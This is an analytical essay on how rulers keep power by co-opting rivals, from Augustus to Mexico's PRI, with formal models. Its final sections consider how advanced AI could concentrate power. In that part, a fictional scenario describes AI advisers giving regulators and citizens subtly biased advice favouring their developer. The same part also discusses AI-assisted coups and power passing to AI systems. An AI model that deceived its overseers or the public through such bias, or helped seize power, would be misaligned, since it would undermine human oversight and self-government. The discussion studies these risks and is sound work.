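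Parliament also has members who did not win a seat. Since 1984, some of the best-performing losing opposition candidates have entered as non-constituency members. Since 1990, a parliamentary committee has also chosen nominated members, now up to nine, for their expertise or public service. Nominated members can vote on ordinary bills but not on constitutional changes, budgets or motions of no confidence. One of them, the law professor Walter Woon, introduced a 1995 act that lets elderly parents claim support from their children. Critics suspect that these seats exist to convince voters that they can hear other views without electing an opposition.

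| Election | PAP share of the vote | PAP seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 54.1% | 43 of 51 |
| 1963 | 46.9% | 37 of 51 |
| 1968 | 86.7% | 58 of 58 |
| 1984 | 64.8% | 77 of 79 |
| 1991 | 61.0% | 77 of 81 |
| 2001 | 75.3% | 82 of 84 |
| 2011 | 60.1% | 81 of 87 |
| 2020 | 61.2% | 83 of 93 |
| 2025 | 65.6% | 87 of 97 |

The vote shares cover only contested seats. The PAP ran unopposed in 51 of 58 seats in 1968 and in five of 97 in 2025.

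On 2 February 1963, in Operation Coldstore, the security forces arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, unionists and activists, including Lim, and held them without trial. A council of British, Malayan and Singaporean representatives had approved the arrests. In the September election the Barisan still won a third of the vote, with many of its leaders in prison. Its members made a serious mistake by walking out of parliament in 1966, and the PAP then held every seat until a by-election in 1981. One former Barisan legislator, Chia Thye Poh, spent 23 years in detention without trial.

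The government has always said that the detainees belonged to a communist conspiracy. The scholar Kumar Ramakrishna defends that view in *Original Sin?* (2015). The historian Thum Ping Tjin argues from British files that the authorities had no good evidence of a conspiracy and that the real purpose of the detentions was political. Communist rebels had recently fought a long war in neighbouring Malaya, so Lee's fear may well have been sincere. But he also needed the Barisan weakened, which would have given him a strong reason to believe the worst about it.

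Lee was open about his views on other matters. He said in 1987 that Singapore would not have progressed if the government had not intervened in people's private lives, and added, "We decide what is right. Never mind what the people think." His admirers see a man who put the survival of a small, vulnerable country first, while his critics point out that he judged for himself what survival required and usually concluded that the PAP had to stay in power.

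Lee stepped down as prime minister in 1990 and died in 2015. The PAP has changed leaders three times, most recently when Lawrence Wong took over in 2024, and has not lost an election. In 2025 it won nearly two-thirds of the vote and about 90 per cent of the seats.

### Comparing the cases

| | Main rewards | What survived in name | Force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | Land and cash for soldiers, grain, rank for nobles | Senate, magistrates | Purge of 43 BC, 25 legions | Died in office; one-man rule continued |
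| Cosimo de' Medici | Loans, jobs, marriages | Signoria, lottery for office | Banishments, troops in 1458 | Died in control; family fell in 1494 and returned |
| Bismarck | Sickness, accident and old-age insurance | Reichstag, which kept real power | Anti-Socialist Laws | Dismissed in 1890; opponents grew |
| Lee Kuan Yew | Homes, growth, careers | Parliament, elections | Detention without trial | Retired in 1990; party still governs |

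Augustus, Cosimo and Lee all handed out rewards before they had defeated their most dangerous opponents, but their rule became hard to challenge only once many of those opponents were dead, abroad or in prison. Bismarck tried to suppress the Social Democrats but left them on the ballot, and he was the only one of the four whose opponents grew stronger. Four cases can't prove that removing opponents caused the later calm, but they make it hard to credit that calm to rewards alone.

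The benefits were real in every case, but they also helped the ruler, so they are weak evidence of motive. Decisions that reduced a ruler's own power would be better evidence, but these four willingly made few of them. Augustus twice considered giving up his position and kept it both times.

The written record also favours the winners. Livius' *Augustus, Res Gestae* calls Augustus's account propaganda, and the account's omissions support this. Augustus says he spared all citizens who asked for mercy, but he doesn't mention the purge or name Antony. He says he refused to become sole supervisor of laws and morals, while Suetonius says he held the role for life. Tacitus complained that flattery had put good historians off writing about the period.

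Leonardo Bruni, Florence's official historian, was also its chancellor when Cosimo returned, as Ianziti (2008) notes in *Leonardo Bruni, the Medici, and the Florentine Histories*. He remained chancellor under the new regime. Machiavelli wrote his history of the city on commission from a Medici cardinal who became pope before it was finished. Lee published long memoirs while his party governed, and many of his imprisoned opponents could tell their side only decades later.

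The choice of cases also adds bias, because these rulers are famous for having lasted or left something behind. Rulers who offered the same rewards but fell within a year rarely had time to leave inscriptions. The list would also look less impressive if it included Julius Nyerere, a widely respected president who presided over economic decline in Tanzania.

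## When does rule by co-optation last, and when does it fail?

Augustus kept his senators rich for forty years, but they could not have forced him to. Anyone who gives up his independence for a post relies on a promise he cannot make the ruler keep, and the bargain makes this commitment problem worse by strengthening the ruler. The problem explains much of how regimes that rule by co-optation fall.

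Milan Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), models a ruler who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still remove the ruler, and established once he has grown too strong for the threat to work. Allies who see him getting stronger may therefore attempt a coup before the dictatorship becomes established.

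The problem remains even if the governor fully intends to keep her promise to the port director, because he can't know what she intends, and she may change her mind or die.

### Why loyal allies get so little

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, models the problem as a short game. Suppose the governor's office is worth 100 million to whoever holds it. The port director can stay loyal, or he can spend 5 million quietly winning over the harbour police. With the police behind him, he could keep 10 million of the harbour revenue without a fight, or spend another 10 million on a revolt with a 40 per cent chance of success. The revolt is worth 40 million to him on average, or 25 million after both costs, so it is his best option if he conspires. He does conspire, because if he stays loyal he threatens nobody, and the governor does best by paying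 him nothing.

Both would be better off if she paid him 30 million to stay loyal, because he would get that instead of 25 million, and she would keep 70 million for certain instead of having a 60 per cent chance of keeping 100 million. But once he has given up the police, she has no reason to pay. If she pays while he still has them, he can take the money and revolt anyway. A weaker director, with no real chance of winning a revolt, would stay loyal and get nothing.

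Magaloni uses this to criticize Gandhi and Przeworski's account of giving the opposition seats, because the ruler can ignore a rival once he has taken his seat and stopped preparing to rebel. But the game has only one round, so it may make the governor seem less trustworthy than she would be over ten years, when cheating one ally would warn the others.

### Promises that allies can check

Magaloni's remedy is for the ruler to let a lasting organisation, usually a party, decide who gets which job. If the governor's party picks the next finance secretary, an ambitious official can expect a career even if the governor dislikes him. For this to work, the party has to control the good jobs and deliver promotions. The governor can still purge people who become too powerful, but each purge makes the others trust the arrangement less.

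Fixed terms for the top job reassure the most senior people, who may not settle for a lesser post. A rival who expects the job to open up in six years has a reason to wait, and less reason to revolt for a job that lasts only six years.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that shared offices also let allies see the accounts. Suppose the governor announces that the harbour had a bad year and she has nothing to distribute. If her allies haven't seen the figures, they can't tell a bad year from a theft. Since they can punish her only by revolting, they have to threaten revolt whenever the money fails to arrive. A council that reviews the budget would prevent many of these crises.

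But the council helps only while its members could still remove her. Suppose governing the island takes 60 per cent of the power on it. If the governor holds 20 per cent herself, she needs allies with another 40, which leaves 40 outside. A challenger who wins over all the outsiders needs half of her allies to defect. If she holds 30 per cent, he needs two-thirds of her allies, and if she holds 40 per cent, he needs all of them.

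This happened in the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. Until Stalin's purges of 1936–38, its members generally followed its rules and decided policy together. Afterwards the formal rules hardly changed, but Stalin made the main decisions with four to eight people he had chosen, often late at night and without records. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his subordinates met regularly without him (39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952).

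In Boix and Svolik's data, dictators with legislatures lasted 8.47 years on average, compared with 6.06 for those without. After adjusting for factors such as income and growth, Boix and Svolik estimate that having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because secure rulers may also be more willing to allow a legislature.

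Magaloni compared regime types between 1950 and 2000, including hegemonic-party regimes, in which other parties can compete but the ruling party keeps winning. Her article supports two estimates of how many of these regimes last ten years.

| Regime | Her survival estimate | Implied by her yearly rates of change |
|---|---|---|
| Single party | 95% | 60% |
| Hegemonic party | about 75% | 50% |
| Military | under 10% | 33% |

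The right-hand column assumes that a regime's chance of changing type is the same every year. Party regimes still last longer under that assumption, but by much less. Military regimes also tend to arise in deeply divided countries, which might have been hard for anyone to govern.

### Seventy-one years of the PRI

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, the PRI, governed from 1929 to 2000, at first under other names. Before then, Mexico's leaders had badly needed a way to make credible promises. The country had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence. After the revolution against the long-ruling Porfirio Díaz, victorious generals fought each other for years. In 1928 an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, who had changed the constitution so that he could be president again.

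Plutarco Elías Calles, Mexico's outgoing president, ruled out his own re-election and brought the surviving warlords, local bosses and regional parties into a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled and lost, and nobody attempted another such revolt. Presidents came to step down every six years. Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) describes the party as an agreement among politicians to share the profits of power while stopping any one of them from taking everything.

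Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, extended the bargain to ordinary people. He organised workers into one national confederation and peasants into another, tied both to the party, and won their loyalty with land reform and social legislation. Critics could form legal parties and sit in the legislature, and the PRI gave up little by allowing this while those parties had no chance of winning.

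The party also bought votes with anything from small kitchen appliances to land titles and public jobs. Scholars disagree about how this worked and how much it helped. *Voting for Autocracy* studies it using data on what more than 2,400 municipalities received from an anti-poverty programme between 1989 and 1994.

*Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2008) explains how rewards and punishments could make people support a party they disliked. Suppose a town receives 5 million pesos a year from the government and would lose it by electing the opposition. A change of national government would be worth 20 million to the town, but would happen only if a majority of towns voted for the opposition. If the town is the only one to do so, it loses the 5 million and the government stays in power. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, this is why no district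 wanted to move first. Mexico's PRI could therefore win fairly counted elections in places where most people wanted it out of power.

Magaloni thinks fraud mattered less to the PRI's long rule than many people assume. For decades the party won most elections by huge margins, often because the opposition had no candidate. The PRI's rallies and painted streets showed its strength, which discouraged ambitious members from leaving.

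The debt crisis of 1982 began more than twenty years of economic stagnation, and elections became closer. In 1988 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, Lázaro's son and a former PRI politician, ran for president against the party. On election night the PRI declared that the new computer system had collapsed. The official result gave its candidate, Carlos Salinas, 50.7 per cent and Cárdenas 32.5 per cent. Magaloni is certain from the memoirs of Miguel de la Madrid, then president, that the party cheated, but she says nobody can establish whether it needed to cheat to win. It may have cheated only to pass 50 per cent, which gave it enough seats to ratify the result alone.

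The government created the Federal Electoral Institute in 1990, and a reform in 1996 made it independent. After 1988 the PRI could hardly convince voters by promising to count honestly, so an independent institute would have made its victories more believable. But the institute also made a dishonest count much harder to arrange. A new financial crisis shrank the economy by about 6 per cent in 1995, and the PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997. In 2000 Vicente Fox of the National Action Party won the presidency by about 43 per cent to 36, and the PRI handed over power peacefully. Gerschewski, drawing on Magaloni, attributes the defeat to younger voters who had never known the years of economic stability.

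### Do the three pillars predict survival?

Mexico fits Gerschewski's framework of legitimation, repression and co-optation fairly well, but one case can't test it. In 2014, Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant tried to test it using elections held by authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2009. They found that the three pillars had limited power to explain which competitive autocracies (those where the opposition has a real chance) survived.

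Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg objected in 2015 to how Lueders and Croissant had applied the framework. One of their complaints was that an indicator merely reflected the definition of an electoral autocracy. This is a serious fault, because a feature that every regime in the sample has by definition can't explain why only some of them lasted. Lueders and Croissant replied the same year.

*Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* (Schneider and Maerz, 2017) reanalysed the same data with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method scores each case from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to a category, such as "highly repressive", and then looks for combinations of categories that nearly always go with survival. A regression usually estimates the average effect of each factor while holding the others constant, so it can miss a pillar that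 works only alongside another, unless the researcher includes that combination.

Schneider and Maerz found that no pillar mattered by itself, but certain combinations were associated with survival. They identified two lasting types of regime, "adaptive" and "rigid", which differ mainly in how they seek legitimacy. But the framework did badly at explaining why autocrats lost.

The survival result is less impressive than it sounds because the incumbents won most of these elections. If nine in ten regimes survive, almost any combination will coincide with survival most of the time. Schneider and Maerz used extra checks for this, but they still had few defeats to study. They also kept Lueders and Croissant's indicators of legitimacy, which they admit have pitfalls. Electoral defeat also doesn't always end a regime. Iran's reformists won in 1997, but the system remained authoritarian.

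Neither method can establish causes. A government that expects to lose may arrest more people, so repression could be correlated with defeat even if it delays defeat. The framework is useful for describing stable regimes, but nobody has shown that it can predict when one will fall.

### How bargains break down

A shortage of money is most dangerous when people can take their support elsewhere. The PRI stayed in power for eighteen years after the debt crisis, until voters had credible alternatives and their votes were counted honestly. In Tunisia and Egypt, Gerschewski describes an unwritten deal in which people stayed quiet in return for tolerable living standards. They broke it in the uprisings of 2011. Boix and Svolik find that recessions raise the risk of coups and revolts, and that legislatures weaken this effect, though both results are of borderline statistical significance.

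Absorbed rivals become a threat when their posts give them followers or money that the ruler can't take back. A ruler can't avoid this risk entirely because, as Meng and colleagues point out, real power sharing needs a way to enforce the deal as well as a share of the spoils. If the port director has his own armed guards, he can be sure the governor will keep paying him, but he can also use the guards against her. Taking former rebels into the army, which Paine lists as a way to share power, carries the same danger. Multiparty elections make leaving easier, because a disappointed insider like Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas can run for office instead of starting a war.

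Groups left out of the bargain can bring it down if they are large enough to organise and want something the ruler's supporters won't give up. Magaloni argues that rivals who broadly agree with the ruler will settle for jobs, but those with very different aims want control of policy, such as the power to appoint the high court or a majority in parliament. Dictators seldom allow this. In Burundi, she writes, rulers from the Tutsi minority refused to share power with the Hutu population, and a series of short-lived military dictatorships followed.

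The leader's death ends the bargain if it depended on the leader personally. The port director may have done the governor favours for twenty years, but the next governor owes him nothing. As the governor ages, the director has reason to look for a new patron or to try for the job himself. She could name a successor early, but then officials would start courting the successor. Monarchies reduce the uncertainty by passing the throne within a family, whose members can all expect to benefit if the system survives. Ruling parties can also reduce it, provided every powerful member believes he might become the next leader. Magaloni notes that many ruling parties in Africa and Asia outlived their founders.

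### Combining rewards with force

In Boix and Svolik's model, adding a million to each ally's pay deters revolt as well as adding a million to the penalty for a failed rebellion. Most rulers use both methods rather than only the cheaper one. Between 1950 and 1990, 80 to 90 per cent of dictatorships had at least one political party. Guriev and Treisman's figure for torture accusations in the 1980s is 96 per cent. If it describes the same regimes, at least three-quarters combined a party with alleged torture. This estimate is rough, because the samples differ and having a party doesn't prove that a ruler co-opted anyone.

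Force can't fully replace rewards, because the ruler has to keep the soldiers and police loyal too. It can also drive opponents into armed rebellion, as Magaloni notes. Rewards win cooperation as well as silence, so the governor gets a working port from her old rival, which she wouldn't get by jailing him. Even so, the PRI also used force, as in 1968, when soldiers shot student demonstrators in Mexico City.

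The political scientist Larry Diamond, whom Magaloni cites, observes that authoritarian rulers use their worst repression and fraud when they are vulnerable. A ruler's restraint in good years is therefore weak evidence of what she would do if the money ran out.

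## What would advanced AI change?

Every ruler described so far depended on people who could refuse. Augustus needed soldiers, Mexico's PRI needed local bosses, and Montesinos needed a bookkeeper, who stole the tape that brought him down. AI that could do most human work would let a ruler govern without many of these people. It could also give the ruler far more to share with supporters and make her more persuasive.

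In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes three dynamics that could concentrate power. The first is power grabs, including military coups that use AI in place of soldiers. Such coups are violent, unlike the methods discussed here. The second is wealth, because AI could make a few people or companies extremely rich. The third is what she calls "epistemics", meaning people's ability to understand what is happening around them. Her colleague Tom Davidson considers power grabs more central than she does. She worries most about combinations of these dynamics, such as the rich buying political influence while a confused public fails to object.

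These worries are about future systems. Hadshar says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its current level. Nobody knows when AI might do most human work. In a survey cited in her profile for 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. They didn't give a 50% chance to the automation of every occupation until 2116.

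### Fewer people who can refuse

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to convince the workers that the work is acceptable, or at least pay them enough to stay. Even billionaires find it hard to turn money into labour, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. Hadshar expects these limits to matter much less for AI, since anyone with enough computing power can run more copies.

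Needing fewer supporters would save the governor little on bribes. In the selectorate model, with a hundred people eligible, she paid ten supporters a total of about 11 million a year. If AI let her manage with one supporter, she would still pay about 10 million, because a challenger could spend his entire budget on tempting that one person. She would gain more from having fewer people who might refuse her on principle. If a machine that obeyed only her replaced the last supporter, a challenger would have nobody to tempt, and she could stop paying bribes.

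Someone using advanced AI to gain power would still need people to run power stations, supply chips and maintain the machines. Governments also adopt technology slowly, partly because existing suppliers resist being replaced. Hadshar worries about this slowness, at least in the military, because an organisation that has barely used AI has little practice at vetting it, and competition with a rival country could then force it to adopt AI in a hurry.

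AI systems might also refuse orders, if developers trained them to follow the law instead of a particular leader. Every automated official would then reject an illegal order. This would protect strongly against a coup but less well against co-optation, which is often legal. The governor broke no law when she hired the columnist or renewed the audit office's grant, so an AI system trained to follow the law would have processed both.

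### A larger surplus to share

Suppose a country's output is 100, of which 60 goes to people outside the ruling group. The group can't double those people's income, because that would take 120. If AI raises output to 1,000, the same doubling would take only 12 per cent of the total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income of people outside the ruling group | 60 | 120 |
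| Income of the ruling group | 40 | 880 |
| Outsiders' share of output | 60% | 12% |

The ruling group could pay elites much more. If the people able to block its plans receive 5 of the 60, it could multiply their income by ten, double the other outsiders' income, and spend only 16 per cent of output. Once output passes 160, it can double all outsiders' income without giving up any of its own.

Hadshar worries that both elites and the general public would accept such a bargain. Anyone who owns capital might become very rich by today's standards, and she doubts that these people would think hard enough about their children's political rights or about people in poor countries who own nothing.

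Some people might still reject the offer because they care about their position relative to others. For every 1 that outsiders receive, the ruling group's income would rise from about 0.67 to 7.33. Doubling an outsider's income won't buy them a house on the best beach if someone in the ruling group, whose income has risen elevenfold relative to theirs, wants it too. A family that struggles to pay for medicine would probably take the money anyway. Relative position is likely to matter most to people who already have high status, including the elites whose consent the ruling group needs.

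The ruling group may also break its promise. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that owners and workers have always needed each other, and that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income if machines ended that dependence. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Output might even shrink in this scenario, leaving no surplus to share. Hadshar does expect some redistribution within rich countries, but notes that they send very little of their wealth to poor ones, even where people are starving.

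The promise is easier to believe in one respect, because even a mildly kind ruler might give up a share as small as 12 per cent. But the recipients would depend on that kindness lasting. Hadshar speculates that AI might one day enforce agreements automatically. If so, it could hold a ruler to her promise, provided the recipients insisted on this while they still had bargaining power.

Powerful people have the most to lose and the best means of resisting. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepts that they will "fight tooth and nail", and in the interview she agrees that they would if they clearly saw what was happening, but she thinks they may not see it. A possible war, mass unemployment and arguments about whether AI systems deserve rights could distract them, and backroom deals between companies might look like ordinary corruption. Each may also agree to go along for little in return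 if he believes that his resistance won't change the result, as the members of Dal Bó's assembly did.

### If the state no longer needs taxpayers

Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. On this view, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services.

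The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments would lose these incentives as more of their revenue came from AI companies. Suppose the island's government collects 100 million a year, 80 million of it from taxes on people's work. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose 40 million. If AI companies paid 90 million and workers only 10 million, it would lose 5 million from the same strike.

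The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that live on oil or diamonds to treat their people badly. Hadshar's examples are the Gulf states, where migrant workers have few rights, and Equatorial Guinea, which she says is run like the ruling family's personal property. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith similarly found that such governments tended to respond to unrest by cutting public goods.

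Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. A common explanation is that it already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. Hadshar suggests that the share of a government's revenue that comes from oil may also matter. In conversation, she gave rough figures of 30 per cent for Norway, 70 per cent for the Gulf states and 90 per cent for Equatorial Guinea. If this explanation is right, Norway is weak evidence about what would happen in a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

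These examples can't settle the dispute, because the country with the strongest institutions is also the one least dependent on oil. A better test would be established democracies that came to rely on a resource for most of their revenue. Both explanations could also be partly true if strong institutions delay the damage but don't prevent it.

Governments also listen to people because of values, not only because of finances. Democracies let retired and unemployed people vote, and many groups fought for decades to win that right. Hadshar agrees that values matter and doesn't expect countries such as the United States to take the vote away. But most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and she thinks values could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Retired people's right to vote is also limited evidence about a world without work, because retired people live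 among workers whom the government still needs.

Workers may gain leverage before they lose it. AI might automate office work well before plumbing or construction, which would raise the value of manual labour for a time. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar path, in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Hadshar sees this early period as an opportunity to strengthen institutions, although rising wages might make it harder to persuade people that institutions need strengthening.

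### Advice from the party under scrutiny

The governor captured the audit office by controlling its grant. A company might capture a regulator without paying it anything, if the regulator relied on the company's AI to understand the industry.

In the fictional merger scenario from Hadshar's profile, the leading company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats on the US government's Oversight Council for AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its main rival, economic models produced for the council predict collapse and Chinese dominance, and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear a persuasive case for it. These advisers are usually less advanced versions of the same companies' models, and weaker models can't detect the bias in the council's systems.

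The members of such a council could be honest, well paid and secure in their jobs. They could vote against Apex without harming their own interests, so the test that distinguished compromise from co-optation wouldn't reveal a problem. But they would have no independent way of knowing when to vote against it. Hadshar thinks armed forces could face the same difficulty if one supplier were far ahead, because only that supplier's systems would be capable enough to check its products.

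Hadshar worries more about slight bias in AI advice than blatant bias, because people might stop using AI if its advice were blatantly biased. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, suggested that most users already expect a chatbot to be biased about its developer. Hadshar replied that one might once have predicted that nobody would believe anything on the internet. She also thinks that officials, judges and journalists will have to use AI to keep up with events, whether or not they trust it.

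AI could also improve oversight, since cheap fact-checking and analysis would help everyone. Hadshar expects people to understand the world better than they would without AI, but still expects a large gap between the public and the most powerful organisations. Governments and large technology companies have more data and computing power, and they may keep their best models to themselves.

It isn't clear how much that gap would matter. An auditor can find a missing million without being as clever as the person who hid it. The island's audit office could also ask a rival company's AI to check the harbour accounts, but its check would be worth little if both systems came from companies that shared an interest in the answer, as Apex and its merger partner did.

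### How persuasive is AI?

The evidence that people are hard to persuade came mostly from leaflets, broadcasts and short visits from canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that could answer each person's objections. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again, and the researchers compared the ratings of people in the persuasive chats with those of people in the non-political chat.

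The human persuaders were competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and had good reason to try hard because the best could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

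| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater.

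The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. So the islanders couldn't count on noticing if the governor's AI exaggerated her record.

The AI was also better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with the AI to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

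*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points in the other. Signing required a name and an email address, and only people who finished the process counted.

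The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the cause and won signatures from people who already did. A ruler might therefore find it easier to get her supporters to act than to turn opponents into active supporters.

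Most of the change in opinion didn't last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in an earlier experiment that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about giving to charity, made about four and a half months after the charity experiment.

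A single conversation therefore shifts opinion briefly, with a small lasting effect. An assistant that someone consults every day could have larger effects, but these experiments didn't test that. Nobody has shown AI producing lasting changes in party loyalty or in how people vote. The participants chose to join paid surveys, so they gave a stranger or a machine more attention than most voters would. They also heard only one side, while in a real campaign a rival's AI might argue the opposite the next day.

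Even if every side had equally persuasive AI, the AI's suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. But cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

The governor might not need to change anyone's mind if she only wants to distract people, as China's propaganda offices do. The experiments with petitions and donations measured whether AI could get people to do something, so they don't show whether it could keep people quiet, which may be more useful to someone who already holds power.

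### Why a ruler might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a ruler who can easily change public opinion may do better to keep the public evenly split than to make everyone agree with her.

In the model, a ruler chooses between two policies each period and needs a majority for the one she wants. She may want the other policy next period if circumstances change. She can move public opinion, but moving it twice as far takes more than twice the resources. The model doesn't depend on her motives, so she could want whatever is best for the public.

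Suppose the governor wants to expand the harbour this year, and 80 per cent of islanders agree. There is a 50 per cent chance that next year she will want to spend the money on roads instead. Getting her way is worth 1,000 to her each year, and moving opinion by a given number of percentage points costs the square of that number.

If she does nothing now and later wants roads, she must cut support for the harbour from 80 to 50 per cent, which costs 900. The chance of this is 50 per cent, so her expected cost is 450. If she cuts support to 70 per cent now, she pays 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of paying another 400 later. That lowers her expected cost to 300, so she spends money to weaken support for her own current policy.

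Over a longer period, a ruler who intervenes keeps pushing opinion towards an even split, where she can change policy most cheaply. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". As persuasion gets cheaper, the ruler has reason to intervene from a wider range of starting points, and she moves opinion faster. Polarisation here means only how evenly opinion divides, so the islanders may disagree without hating each other.

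A rival can reverse the result by giving the governor a reason to build broad agreement. Suppose she and an opponent take turns in office and always want opposite policies. If she leaves opinion evenly split, he can get his way at almost no cost. If she instead raises support for her policy to 82 per cent, bringing it down 32 points to an even split would cost him 1,024, more than the policy is worth to him. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

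Whether the governor can deter the opponent by building up support depends on the price of persuasion. At half the price, support must reach about 95 per cent before the opponent gives up. At a quarter of the price, he could overturn even unanimous support by spending 625, so the governor can't keep him out. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, when persuasion is very cheap, opinion again tends towards an even split because neither side can deter the other.

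The model assumes that once a ruler shifts public opinion, it stays there until someone spends resources to shift it again. The follow-up experiment suggests that AI's effects on opinion mostly fade within a year, which would make both strategies less useful. The model also considers only one political question at a time, and Kunievsky doesn't test whether any real leader has behaved this way.

### Drift without a plan

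Co-optation requires someone to do it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted that to happen. They call this process gradual disempowerment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states have mostly served people because they could not function without them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies have to produce things people want. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear.

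AI could weaken each of these links through ordinary decisions. A bank automates its loan department because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because it can't keep up otherwise. Lonely people turn to AI companions, which have unlimited patience. Companies that profit from automation then spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

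People might become richer even as they lose power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have better means of making and sharing art than ever but remain marginal in the states around them.

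If the governor died or lost an election, the columnist could go back to his old job. Gradual disempowerment has no ruler to remove and no bargain to break, so people would have to respond to it differently. Power might also end up with AI systems instead of people. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she sets this case aside only for convenience. A ruler could still take advantage of gradual disempowerment, because she would have to co-opt fewer people if most had already lost their influence.

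Kulveit and colleagues argue that having human owners who can tell AI systems to serve people would not ensure that they do, because competition punishes owners who supervise closely. Their rivals can act faster and more cheaply. This is plausible for companies in an open market, but a law requiring all of them to keep people in charge would remove much of the disadvantage, at least within one country. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether governments would pass and enforce such laws before companies gained too much influence over them. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. Labour's share of income has long been stable, so past data offer little evidence about what would happen if it collapsed.

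### When power stays spread

Power is more likely to stay divided if several developers have AI of similar quality. Governments could then check one company's advice against another's, and no supplier could easily dictate terms. Carvalho thinks economic concentration depends largely on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models. However, he doesn't think this affects whether elites stop needing workers, since ten AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one could. Competition can also worsen gradual disempowerment by forcing each company to automate as fast as its rivals. Even if the companies were evenly matched, a small group of their executives could still make the important decisions.

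Slower progress would give courts, legislatures and voters time to react. It would also make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, less likely to put one company far ahead. Hadshar thinks some of the most violent scenarios depend on such an explosion, but she still worries about what could happen if progress is slower. Over several decades, a government could come to rely on revenue from AI, and biased information would have more time to influence people.

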